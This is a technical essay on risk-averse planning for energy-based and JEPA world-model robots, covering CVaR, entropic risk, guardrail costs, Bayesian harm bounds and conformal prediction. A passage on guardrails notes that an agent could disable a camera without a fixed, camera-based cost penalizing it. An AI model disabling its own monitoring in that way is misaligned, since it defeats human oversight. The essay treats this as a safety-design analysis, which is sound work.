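| Expected cost | Σ P(y) c(y) | 0.47 | The probability of every costly outcome |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.5 | (1/θ) ln Σ P(y) exp(θ c(y)) | 4.2 | The same, with more precision for the costliest outcomes |
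| Conditional value at risk (CVaR), worst 5% | Average cost in the worst 5% of cases | 9.5 | The upper tail of the distribution of costs |
| Chance constraint | Probability of harm must stay below δ | 4.7% | The probability of one event |
| Worst case | max c(y) | 10 | A list of the outcomes that can happen |

Entropic risk averages exp(θc) instead of the cost c, which gives large costs extra weight, then takes the logarithm and divides by θ to turn the result back into a cost. As the caution parameter θ increases from near zero, entropic risk moves from the expected cost towards the worst-case cost. CVaR here is the average cost over the worst 5% of outcomes. Falls, which cost 10 each, make up 4.74 of those 5 percentage points, so CVaR is 10 × 4.74/5 ≈ 9.5.

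Carrying the cup has a cost of only 0.2, so even an agent that minimizes expected cost should carry it. If the cost of carrying were 1, that agent would slide the cup, but an agent using entropic risk, CVaR or the worst case would still carry it. A chance constraint allows sliding if the limit on the probability of a fall is 5% and forbids it if the limit is 1%, however bad a fall would be.

An agent can compare the worst cases of its actions without probabilities, but it needs a list of possible outcomes, which an unnormalized energy function doesn't supply. Any outcome with finite energy is possible to some degree, including the carried cup slipping from the gripper, so without a cut-off both actions have a worst case of 10.

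In a plan with several steps, CVaR can be applied to each step's cost or to the total. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) computes the CVaR of each step's cost and then minimizes the expected sum, so existing planners only need a new cost function. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe the full state.) The paper warns that this can understate the risk of a whole plan when costs at different steps are correlated. Suppose a gripper jams at the start of 10% of runs, which makes each of the next ten steps cost 1, and other runs cost nothing. Once the robot knows whether the gripper has jammed, each step's cost is certain, so its CVaR equals the cost itself. The expected sum is then 1, although the worst 10% of runs cost 10.

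*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) instead applies CVaR at every step to the cost of that step plus everything after it, which gives 10 for the gripper. However, this pessimism compounds over steps, so if two steps each have an independent 10% chance of a cost of 1, iterated CVaR is 2, while the average cost of the worst 10% of runs is 1.1.

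### Two normalizers, or samples

Substituting the Gibbs distribution into the definition of entropic risk gives

entropic risk = (1/θ) [ ln Σ exp(−βE(y) + θc(y)) − ln Σ exp(−βE(y)) ]

The first term in the brackets is the log normalizer of an altered model, in which each energy is lower by θc/β, making costly outcomes more plausible. The second is ln Z. For sliding the cup, the two terms are ln(1 + e²) ≈ 2.13 and ln(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.05. Their difference divided by 0.5 is about 4.2.

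An agent that can compute neither term can still estimate the risk from samples, because standard samplers need only energy differences. The average of c over the samples estimates the expected cost, the average of exp(θc) gives the entropic risk, and the average of c over the costliest 5% of samples gives the CVaR. These estimates require samples in the right proportions, which the agent won't get if training gave separate groups of outcomes the wrong weights or if the sampler gets stuck in one group.

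Even perfect samples can miss a rare disaster. Fifty samples of sliding contain no fall 9% of the time, and every estimate of the risk is then zero. Searching over plans makes this worse. If a planner scores 300 equally risky plans with fifty separate samples each, about 26 of them will look perfectly safe by luck, almost enough to fill the 30 places in the next round. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) uses the same random numbers for every plan in a round, so that differences between plans come from their actions. All the plans may still look safe at once. A 99% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand disaster at least once takes about 4,600 samples, so a search that scores 9,000 plans would need over 41 million predicted futures.

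Energy models allow a more efficient method, called importance sampling. The designer lowers each energy by θc/β, as in the first normalizer, and samples from the altered model. With θ = 0.5, falls make up 88% of these samples. Weighting each sample by exp(−θc) and dividing by the total weight corrects for the alteration, again without a normalizer. The estimated chance of a fall averages close to the correct 4.7%, and the chance that fifty samples all show the same kind of outcome is now only 0.2%. The designer needs a cost function that gives sensible values for every representation the sampler reaches, including those that match no real scene.

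A third option is to train a network to predict the distribution of the cost directly, without predicting the outcomes. The cost is a single number, and all five rules depend only on its distribution. *RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) does this for a planner that generates future states by denoising. A separate network predicts quantiles of a plan's total reward, such as the level that the reward falls below 5% of the time. For that quantile, the training loss penalizes an overestimate 19 times as heavily as an equally large underestimate, so the loss is lowest when 5% of the recorded rewards fall below the prediction. The average of the lowest quantiles gives the CVaR of the reward, where higher is better, and the planner follows its gradient towards plans that earn more reward in bad cases.

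Users can change the degree of caution without retraining. Gong tested this on a simulated running robot that loses reward for going too fast. With training data from an expert, planning for the worst 5% of outcomes instead of the worst 20% raised the average reward in the worst tenth of episodes from 742 to 826 and lowered the overall average from 1,463 to 1,361. These differences are no larger than the variation between training runs, but they went in the same direction on all three datasets. On a task where the direct route crosses a hazardous area, the planner spent 269 time steps per episode in the hazard, compared with 1,902 for a diffusion method that doesn't account for risk. Part of that gap may come from generally better planning. The approach requires recorded rewards, which unlabelled video doesn't contain.

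### The penalized worst case

All of these methods rely on how often bad outcomes happen, through either probabilities or samples. The sceptic's argument about energy-based agents started from the premise that caution requires this. One rule that avoids it considers the worst outcome but discounts implausible ones:

penalized worst case = max over y of [ c(y) − λ (E(y) − min E) ]

Here min E is the lowest energy of any outcome of the same action, and the positive number λ sets how much cost one unit of energy cancels. For sliding the cup with λ = 1, staying on the table scores 0 and falling scores 10 − 3 = 7. The action's score is the higher of the two, 7, so the robot carries the cup instead. With λ = 0, an action's score is its worst-case cost, and with a very large λ, only the most plausible outcome counts.

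The rule needs two searches per action, one for the lowest energy and one for the highest penalized cost. Subtracting min E removes the arbitrary constant that an action's energies may contain. The rule doesn't sum over outcomes, so it also applies to energy functions with no finite normalizer. An energy that levels off is still a problem, because if no energy is more than 5 above the minimum, then with λ = 1 every action that could conceivably end in a fall scores at least 5, including carrying the cup.

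The penalized worst case is the limit of entropic risk as β and θ grow with their ratio β/θ = λ fixed, because the largest term then dominates each of the two sums. The two rules can be close even far from this limit. For example, with β = θ = 1, the entropic risk of sliding is 6.95.

Philosophers and economists arrived at similar rules for other reasons. In ranking theory, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced in 1988, each possibility has a rank that measures how firmly an agent disbelieves it, with 0 meaning no disbelief. The rank of an event is the lowest rank among its possibilities, and an agent updates on new information by subtracting a rank, where probability theory would divide. Energies have exactly this structure once the minimum is subtracted, giving E − min E. Hild and Spohn showed in 2008 that the way an agent gives up beliefs fixes its ranks only up to a positive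 multiple, so ranks have no natural unit, and neither do energies.

Possibility theory, which Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed from an idea of Lotfi Zadeh's, uses a scale from 0 to 1 on which an event is as possible as its most possible outcome. Taking exp(−(E − min E)) as the possibility gives 1 for the cup staying and 0.05 for a fall. In Dubois and Prade's pessimistic decision rule, restated for costs, each outcome counts for its cost or its possibility, whichever is lower, and the action is as bad as its worst outcome:

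max over y of min( possibility of y, c(y) )

If a fall has a cost of 1 on this scale, sliding scores 0.05. The rule assumes that costs and possibilities share a scale, so someone has to decide how bad an outcome must be to match a possibility of 0.05. In the penalized worst case, they make that decision by choosing λ.

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent considered an agent that has a probabilistic model but suspects it is wrong. Under their multiplier preferences, the agent imagines an adversary who replaces the model's distribution P with a worse one, p, and pays for the difference:

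max over p of [ expected cost under p − (1/θ) KL(p ‖ P) ]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is the entropic risk. For sliding with θ = 0.5, the adversary's best choice is to raise the chance of a fall from 4.7% to 88%. That makes the expected cost 8.8, and the adversary pays 4.65 for the change, which leaves 4.2. Entropic risk thus has two readings, as a dislike of large losses and as a distrust of the model.

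Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini generalized this in 2006 to variational preferences, which they derived from axioms about consistent choice. These preferences allow any convex penalty that is zero for at least one distribution. If the penalty is λ times the average of E − min E under p, the adversary can do no better than to put all the probability on one outcome, and the result is the penalized worst case. (Their penalty applies to states of the world that are the same for every action, so here a state must specify what each action would lead to.) An agent can therefore be cautious and still satisfy those axioms without assigning probabilities to outcomes, so the sceptic's first premise is false.

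### What the penalized worst case leaves out

The drawback is that the rule does not account for how many things can go wrong. Suppose sliding the cup could end in twenty kinds of fall, each with an energy of 3 and a cost of 10.

| | One kind of fall | Twenty kinds of fall |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fall | 4.7% | 50% |
| Expected cost | 0.47 | 5.0 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 1 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| Penalized worst case, λ = 1 | 7 | 7 |

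Ranking theory and possibility theory both rate an event by its most likely outcome. When outcomes are continuous, this rule ignores how broad a dangerous region is, so a push that leads to disaster along only one narrow path can score the same as a push that almost any disturbance would ruin.

The other problem is choosing λ. A designer can set it to match a choice they already know how to make. Sliding and carrying have the same expected cost when the chance of a fall is 2%, which at β = 1 is an energy gap of ln 49 ≈ 3.9. Setting λ to 9.8/3.9 ≈ 2.5 makes the penalized worst-case rule switch between them at the same point. But for an accident that costs 100, minimizing expected cost would allow a chance of 0.2%, while the penalized worst-case rule with the same λ would require an energy gap of almost 40, or a chance below one in 10¹⁷. A λ that suits broken cups is therefore far too strict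 for much worse accidents, because the discount grows only in proportion to the energy gap while the probability shrinks exponentially.

Replacing the cost with its logarithm and setting λ = β fixes this. The score is then the logarithm of the largest single value of c(y) exp(−β(E − min E)). For sliding, that value is 10e⁻³ ≈ 0.50, close to the expected cost of 0.47. But this version needs the right β, and it still counts twenty kinds of fall as one. An agent can be cautious without probabilities, but to be cautious in proportion to the danger, it seems to need most of what probabilities provide.

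### Guardrail costs and the mean prediction

LeCun's designs rely on guardrail costs for safety. Meta AI's summary of the 2022 proposal, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, says the hard-wired part of the agent's cost covers things such as damage to the agent and violations of fixed behavioural constraints. LeCun's (2024) Harvard lecture slides, *Objective-Driven AI*, apply guardrail costs to every predicted state along a plan and conclude that they can make systems "safe by construction". The planner in LeCun's (2026) slides, *World Models*, still includes the guardrails.

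People can inspect a hard-wired cost function, and learning a new task can't weaken it. But the planner computes the cost from predicted states, so the construction guarantees only that the predicted states are safe.

That guarantee is weak if the model predicts a mean. Suppose a robot pushes a tray along a narrow shelf, and the tray falls off if it drifts more than 1 centimetre from the centre line. A certain push makes it drift 2 centimetres, left or right with equal probability, so the tray always falls. A predictor trained with squared error predicts the mean drift, which is 0. The guardrail cost there is zero, so the plan passes. Giving the guardrail more weight doesn't help, because any multiple of zero is zero. More training data doesn't help either, because 0 is the correct mean. Predicting the mean can also make the guardrail reject a safe plan. If the robot steers around a vase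 and may pass it on either side, the mean path goes through the vase.

The remedy is to apply the guardrail to each possible outcome before combining the results. In LeCun's 2024 slides, a planner can do this by sampling the latent variables for different futures from a prior or sweeping them through a set. Sampling requires a prior with the right probabilities, while sweeping requires someone to decide which values the set includes, which is the same difficulty as with the plain worst case. The slides also describe energy models with a penalty R(z) on the latent variable z. LeCun doesn't propose it, but subtracting λR(z) from the guardrail cost of each future would turn the sweep into a penalized worst case.

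Engineers can also keep the single prediction and add a margin around it. Conformal methods measure how far predictions were off on held-out cases and choose a margin that would have covered, say, 95% of them. In the shelf example, the prediction is always off by 2 centimetres, so the margin includes both harmful outcomes and the plan correctly fails the check. The margin also includes the vase, so this method does not prevent the needless rejection.

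*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to a frozen JEPA. One added model predicts the robot's relative motion from the predicted representations, and another identifies unsafe regions from the current image. The planner then rejects trajectories whose margins violate a physical constraint. In three sets of closed-loop tests, the robot succeeded in 84.4%, 82.3% and 99.0% of trials, with no observed violations. The accompanying guarantee is narrower than the tests. It covers only a plan that the robot carries out without replanning, and only at the boundaries between blocks of actions. It also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases (exchangeability) and that a safe fallback exists at the start. Searching over plans can undermine exchangeability if the calibration cases didn't come from the same search.

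*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) similarly adds conformal margins to planning with LeWorldModel. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) trains small networks to predict calibrated risks from a JEPA's representations, and plans using both these risks and latent distance. Its world model only ranks a fixed number of proposals from a separate optimizer, which limits how far the search can exploit the model's errors.

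### A bound on the probability of harm

According to *Panel Discussion*, an attendee's notes on a 2026 workshop where LeCun and Yoshua Bengio both spoke, Bengio argued that any optimizer will exploit a world model that makes only point predictions, and that the model should represent its own uncertainty so that the system can be conservative. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues had already described a possible guardrail of this kind in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They treat harm as an event whose probability depends on which theory of the world is true. Since the true theory is unknown, they look for an upper bound on the probability of harm under it.

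Suppose three theories describe how a new kind of cup behaves. The posterior is how probable each theory is, given the data so far.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm from a push | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.0007 |
| B | 25% | 2% | 0.005 |
| C | 5% | 40% | 0.02 |

The sum of the products, 2.6%, is the average chance of harm. A guardrail that used this average and blocked anything above 5% would allow the push, which would be a serious mistake if C is the true theory. Bengio and colleagues instead use the chance of harm under the theory with the largest product, a plausible but cautious theory. Here that theory is C, which gives a 40% chance of harm, so the guardrail blocks the push. They prove that if the data are independent draws from the true theory, and that theory had a positive prior probability, then from some point on the chosen theory's chance of harm is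 never below the true one. The theorem doesn't determine when that point comes.

An agent's data are rarely independent, because its own actions affect what it sees. For this case, the paper ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one that holds at least a share α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps. With α = 0.1, the guardrail keeps A and B and drops C, so the bound is 2%. With α = 0.04 it keeps C and the bound is 40%. The bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ if

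α < δ × prior probability of the true theory

With three theories that started out equally probable and a required confidence of 95%, α has to be below 0.017, so C stays in.

This rule resembles the penalized worst case because both select the worst possibility that is plausible enough. But this rule takes the maximum over theories and uses ordinary probabilities within each theory, so if there are twenty kinds of fall, all twenty add to the risk.

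Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold. The agent chooses up to 25 times per episode and must infer which of 1,024 possible settings determines the rewards. A guarantee with 95% confidence would require α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. With middling values of α, the guardrail performed much like the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. With large values, it usually underestimated the danger of the most dangerous actions. Even when the guardrail was given the true theory, many episodes ended in an explosion if the limit was 10% per action, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a combined risk of 93%.

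The paper lists overcaution and the difficulty of computing the posterior among its open problems. The posterior is especially hard to compute for unnormalized models, where it is doubly intractable. An ensemble of energy models could serve as a rough substitute, using the highest chance of harm among its members as the estimate, but the theorem wouldn't cover this approach.

The two kinds of guardrail also differ in how they define harm. LeCun's definition is fixed in advance, while the Bayesian one can be uncertain. For example, harm might mean a broken cup under one theory and a broken cup on camera under another. The two theories fit the data equally well as long as the camera works, so with a small enough α the guardrail keeps both. If disabling the camera also counts as harmful under the first theory, the guardrail will block that action. A fixed guardrail cost computed from the camera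 image wouldn't penalize it.

### Planning around irreversible outcomes

Chowdhury and colleagues ran the most direct test of risk-sensitive planning with a joint-embedding model, using LeWorldModel without changing its weights. In seven of their nine simulated tasks, the direct route crosses a hazard such as thin ice, a pit or a hole in the table. A typical crossing fails half the time, and a failure puts the goal out of reach for the rest of the episode. LeWorldModel predicts the mean of the two outcomes, a safe crossing and a fall, so the predictions its own planner uses never include a fall.

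Their method, CoLaP, adds a small network that turns each predicted representation into random samples of what might really come next. The training loss is the energy score, a proper scoring rule that has nothing to do with energy functions:

average distance from the samples to the actual outcome − ½ × average distance between two samples

The first term keeps the samples close to what happened, and the second rewards them for spreading out. The loss is lowest when the samples follow the true distribution, and it requires no density or normalizer. The network was trained on 5,000 episodes that were not in LeWorldModel's training data, because a model's errors on its own training data are misleadingly small. Half of the network's training sequences came from places where a random outcome could occur. The researchers found these places using the simulator's record of positions, which a robot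 learning from video alone wouldn't have.

CoLaP also replaces latent distance with a learned estimate of the time needed to reach the goal. The estimate for a trip can differ from the estimate for the return trip. Falling through the ice takes one step, but the agent never climbs out in any recorded episode, so training makes the estimated return time large. The planner therefore learns, without failure labels, which outcomes are irreversible. CoLaP also lets a plan branch depending on what the agent observes after the first steps.

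| Planner | Average success on nine tasks |
|---|---|
| LeWorldModel's own planner | 45.4% |
| One predicted future, estimated time to goal | 53.6% |
| Eight sampled futures, average time | 60.0% |
| Eight sampled futures, CVaR (average of the worst two) | 58.1% |
| CoLaP, with branching | 66.8% |

Sampling alone raised success on four of the tasks by an average of only 6.5 percentage points when the planner scored the futures by latent distance, compared with 21 points when it used the estimated time. An agent that has fallen through the ice close to the goal still scores well by latent distance, so predicting the fall doesn't lead the planner to avoid it.

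CVaR did slightly worse than the plain average. This is weak evidence against risk aversion, because the benchmark measures success rates and counts all failures equally, so giving extra weight to the worst ones can help little. The average was enough because a fall uses up the whole episode. In the paper's example, crossing the ice takes 10 steps, a detour takes 20, and a fall counts as 50. With a 50% chance of falling, crossing takes 30 steps on average, so the planner chooses the detour. But it would cross whenever the chance of falling was below 25%. That threshold is far too high for a robot that a fall would destroy, so the designer would have to add a larger penalty for falling or a more risk-averse rule.

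The hazards were also common enough to show up in eight samples. Planning with eight sampled futures instead of one predicted future raised success on the four tasks from 70.1% to 91.4%, and using more than eight didn't improve it further. Eight samples miss a hazard with a 50% chance only 0.4% of the time, but they would miss the cup's fall, which has a 4.7% chance, 68% of the time. Detecting rarer hazards reliably would take many more samples.

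CoLaP was best or tied for best on all six navigation and reaching tasks, but not on the three that involve moving objects. In one of these, the robot has to move a block past a pit. The safe route is longer than the planning horizon, so CoLaP rarely completed it and succeeded in 13.5% of trials. LeWorldModel's own planner pushed the block straight across the pit and succeeded in 37.5%. A robot that can't find the safe route could leave the block where it is to avoid risking the pit, but the benchmark counts that as a failure too.

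## When to abstain

A robot abstains when it leaves a block where it is instead of risking a push past a pit. Abstaining has a drawback too, because the job stays undone or someone else has to do it. In two papers on machine recognition, published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when abstaining is worthwhile despite that drawback.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs d. An answer that is right with probability p has an expected cost of 1 − p, so answering is cheaper than abstaining when

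p > 1 − d

With d = 0.2, a system should answer only if its best answer has more than an 80% chance of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, so the system doesn't need the exact probability. But its estimate has to fall on the correct side of the threshold, and a badly calibrated model often gets this wrong.

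For example, the overconfident model gave cups a 99% chance of staying on the table when pushed from the middle, where 70% did, and a 60% chance near the edge, where 30% did. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a fall and 0.2 for abstaining. A robot that acts on these forecasts pushes in the middle, where its expected penalty is 0.3, and abstains near the edge. Its average penalty is 0.25, which is worse than the 0.2 it would get by never pushing.

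### A score and a threshold

A designer with held-out data can set a rule for abstaining without using probabilities. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes a selective classifier (a term from a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener) as a predictor combined with a selector that releases or withholds each prediction. The selector can compare any score with a threshold, provided the score tends to rank successes above failures. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system answers, and risk is its error rate in those cases. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve.

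Suppose a designer sorts ten held-out pushes from most to least confident, and the fifth, eighth and tenth are failures.

| Pushes the robot would make | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 40% | 0% |
| First 5 | 50% | 20% |
| First 7 | 70% | 14% |
| First 8 | 80% | 25% |
| All 10 | 100% | 30% |

To keep the risk below 15%, the designer puts the threshold between the seventh and eighth pushes. Setting a threshold in practice takes far more than ten cases, because here one more failure among the first seven would double the estimated risk. The risk would be zero up to 70% coverage if the score ranked all three failures last, and about 30% at every coverage if the score were useless.

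Only the order of the scores affects the curve, so the overconfident model has the same curve as its recalibrated version. If the robot makes only the pushes from the middle of the table, the model's coverage is 50% and its risk is 30%. The curve shows, before the robot breaks anything, that no threshold on the model's forecasts lowers the risk to 15%.

The lowest energy among the outcomes is a poor score for deciding when to abstain, because an energy model defines energies only up to an arbitrary constant. The gap between the two lowest energies is safer because the constant cancels.

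### Conformal prediction

Selective prediction either gives one answer or none. Conformal prediction gives a set of answers, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the true one. The split version uses one part of the data to train the model and another part to calibrate it. With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, it works like this:

1. Train the energy model and then leave it unchanged.
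2. For each of the 99 cases, compute the energy of the outcome that actually happened.
3. Sort these 99 energies and take the 90th smallest as the threshold q.
4. In a new case, put every outcome with an energy of at most q into the set.

If q is 3.2, the set for the cup with energies 1, 3 and 4 contains "slides and stops" and "tips over". If q is 2.5, the set contains only "slides and stops".

The guarantee holds if the new case and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The energy of the new case's true outcome is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the cases. There is a 90% probability that its rank is 90 or lower, in which case it is no larger than q and the set contains the true outcome. For N calibration cases and a permitted share of misses ε, *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and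 colleagues, 2023) gives the cutoff rank as (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

This argument uses only the order of the energies, so it doesn't matter whether they have the right scale, a finite normalizer or any connection with frequencies. Doubling every energy doubles q and leaves the sets the same. The argument would hold even if the energies were random numbers, but each outcome would then enter the set about 90% of the time, so an average set would contain 2.7 of the three outcomes and be almost useless to the robot. A bad energy function makes the sets larger but not less reliable. Ren and colleagues note that the sets are smallest on average when the scores are the true conditional probabilities.

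The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. With 99 calibration cases, coverage varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter threshold so that the target coverage would hold for 99% of calibration sets. To limit misses to one in a thousand, a designer needs at least 999 calibration cases.

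A JEPA can be calibrated on unlabelled video, because its prediction error can be measured once the next frame arrives. Calibration gives a set of representations that forms a ball around the prediction. The ball has the same radius for every push, so it may be larger than necessary for some pushes and too small for others.

### What the average hides

An arbitrary constant in the energies causes the same problem. Suppose a robot works equally often at two tables, A and B, where the cup behaves identically, with outcome probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. The model adds 5 to every energy at table B. With plenty of calibration data and a 90% target, q is 6.

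| | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Energies (slides and stops, tips, falls) | 1, 3, 4 | 6, 8, 9 |
| Outcomes in the set | All three | Slides and stops |
| Coverage | 100% | 84% |

The average coverage is 92%, as promised, but the robot is too cautious at table A and doesn't consider any accident at table B. Subtracting the lowest energy in each situation from all the energies in that situation fixes this. The energies then become 0, 2 and 3 at both tables and q is 2, so both sets contain sliding and tipping, and the coverage is 96%.

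Designers can also let the threshold vary with the input. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) multiply a standard conformal score by a factor based on the classifier's free energy, which Liu and colleagues used to detect unfamiliar images (*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*). This is equivalent to using a stricter threshold for inputs that are easy for the classifier and a looser one for inputs that are hard. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, the average prediction set shrank from 25.8 labels to 22.9 at a 99% coverage target, but hardly changed at 90%. The coverage guarantee holds even if free energy is a bad measure of difficulty.

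No threshold can restore information that the encoder has discarded. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a JEPA world model that steers a simulated ball through a maze. A block sits somewhere in the maze, and only the camera images show where. A safety filter scores each proposed action and makes the ball brake if the score is too high. They calibrated the filter on 598 hazardous actions so that it would accept at most 2% of new hazardous actions. They compared three representations.

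| Representation used by the filter | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| The world model's, trained with safety labels added | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| From a separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

All three filters met the target to within sampling error, but the one using the world model's own representation accepted almost one in six of the actions made hazardous by the block. The world model's encoder had left the block out of that representation. The filters were also tested on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. This filter never accepted the safe action while refusing the hazardous one. It also had to refuse many safe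 actions to meet the target. With the filter that used a separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did with no filter. These results come from one maze and one world model, but training an encoder to predict representations does not specifically encourage it to keep a small object that matters only for safety.

Finite data can't guarantee coverage for every individual input, as Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) note in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. A designer can guarantee coverage separately for each group chosen in advance, but has to know which groups matter.

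### From prediction sets to cautious choices

An agent that compares the worst cases of its actions needs a list of outcomes to consider. A conformal set provides that list, but an energy function alone doesn't. Kiyani and colleagues show that there is a principled reason to combine worst-case comparison with conformal sets.

They consider an agent that observes x, chooses an action a(x) and receives a utility u that also depends on an unknown outcome Y. Along with the action, the agent states a certificate ν(x), a level of utility that it expects to reach. The certificates have to satisfy

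P( u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) ) ≥ 1 − α

and the agent tries to make the average certificate as high as possible. For a single case, this amounts to maximizing the value at risk, the level of utility that an action reaches with probability at least 1 − α.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that if an agent knows only a prediction set with coverage 1 − α, and α is below 0.5, its best policy against the least favourable data distribution is the max-min rule, which picks the action with the best worst-case outcome within the set. They also prove that an agent using this rule loses nothing compared with knowing the whole distribution, provided the sets are designed for its utility function. For every optimal policy, some prediction sets let the max-min rule achieve the same average certificate.

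Their main experiment uses chest X-rays. Suppose the prediction set for a patient contains "normal" and "COVID-19". The utilities in the experiment are then:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Worst case | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Under the max-min rule, the agent orders more tests, which is a way of abstaining from a diagnosis. An agent that maximizes expected utility takes no action unless the chance of COVID-19 is above 43%. In the experiment, such an agent took no action for more than 60% of the patients who had COVID-19, even though its probabilities had been recalibrated. With α = 0.02, the cautious method cut that share to below 10% and reduced average utility by less than 5%.

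An energy-based planner can use the max-min rule with sets obtained by thresholding its energies, and the guarantee still holds. But the optimal sets generally don't come from thresholding a score. Computing them requires estimated probabilities, so an agent without good probabilities can keep the guarantee but may give up more utility than necessary. The optimal sets also tend to concentrate the permitted misses where covering more outcomes would lower the certificate most, which may be where caution gives up a lot of utility.

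Like a chance constraint, value at risk ignores how bad the rare outcomes are. If a cup has a 4% chance of falling and α is 5%, a valid set can leave out the fall, and the agent then doesn't consider it.

The result also assumes exchangeable cases, a known utility function, and an outcome that doesn't depend on the action. The last assumption holds when a doctor chooses a treatment, since the patient already has COVID-19 or doesn't, but it fails when a planner's push affects whether a cup falls. A planner fits this framework only if Y describes hidden facts, such as the friction of the table, that determine what every possible push would do.

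A guarantee averaged over actions can hide a dangerous action. A robot that carries a cup in 90% of cases and never drops it, but slides it in the other 10% and fails half of those times, has an overall failure rate of 5%. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, require the guarantee to hold separately for each action the agent takes, which would rule out this policy at α = 5%. Their theorem for this stricter requirement is weaker, because their prediction sets always yield a policy that meets it, but a better policy may exist that no such sets produce. The method also calibrates one threshold per action, so it suits a short list of treatments better than the continuous actions of a robot arm.

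### Robots that ask for help

A robot can also use the size of a prediction set to decide when to ask a person. In KnowNo, a system that Ren and colleagues built in 2023, a language model proposes up to four next steps for a robot, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The system uses the model's probabilities for these options as conformal scores. If the prediction set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help. For example, if the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter, the set should include both, and the robot should ask which one to use.

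If the person always answers correctly, the robot fails only when the right option is missing from the set, so the coverage guarantee is also a guarantee on task completion. KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than the baselines. In tasks with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps aren't exchangeable. Whole tasks still can be, so Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole tasks and gave each one the score of its worst step.

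KnowNo assumes that the robot can execute whichever step it selects. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption by using a world model. The robot samples ten action sequences, predicts the result of each as a video, and has a vision-language model describe the videos. Conformal prediction then selects a set of options from the descriptions and "none of the above". If the set contains a single description, the robot acts, and if it contains several options, the robot asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its movements.

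In a task of placing a cup in one of two bins, people had to intervene in about 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when disagreement within an ensemble triggered requests for help. Disagreement about movements is a poor reason to ask for help if all the movements would work, as when a robot can grasp a cup in several ways. The 85% guarantee assumes that the descriptions match what would really happen, so it doesn't cover the world model's errors. A JEPA would also need an added decoder, since it produces no video to describe.

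Other successors change what they calibrate or train. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model for use with conformal sets. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses complete runs of a task to calibrate the threshold for asking, so an error counts only if the task fails. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a network to recognize when a robot needs help and uses conformal prediction only as a baseline.

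The number of options in a set doesn't measure how much is at stake. A robot that asks whenever it has two options will ask a pointless question if the counter holds two identical plastic bowls. The max-min rule would pick either bowl, because the worst case is harmless. It could also reject an action when the set contains only one outcome and that outcome is bad.

### When the agent's choices change its data

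All these guarantees depend on exchangeability, which an agent tends to break by acting. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filter on random actions, whereas the planner proposes actions found by search, and they leave the extension of the guarantee for future work. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) describes a similar shift in the states a controller reaches. People may also adapt to the agent. If pedestrians learn that a delivery robot always stops, more of them may step in front of it, and the old calibration data no longer describe their behaviour. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) examines what coverage is possible once such behaviour has settled, and finds that the feedback increases the amount of data needed.

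*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that conformal prediction can in theory handle any distribution shift, including shifts the agent causes, but the general method is impractical to compute. Even if it could be computed, using the prediction sets to choose a policy would void the guarantee, because the choice favours policies that happen to look safer in the data than they are.

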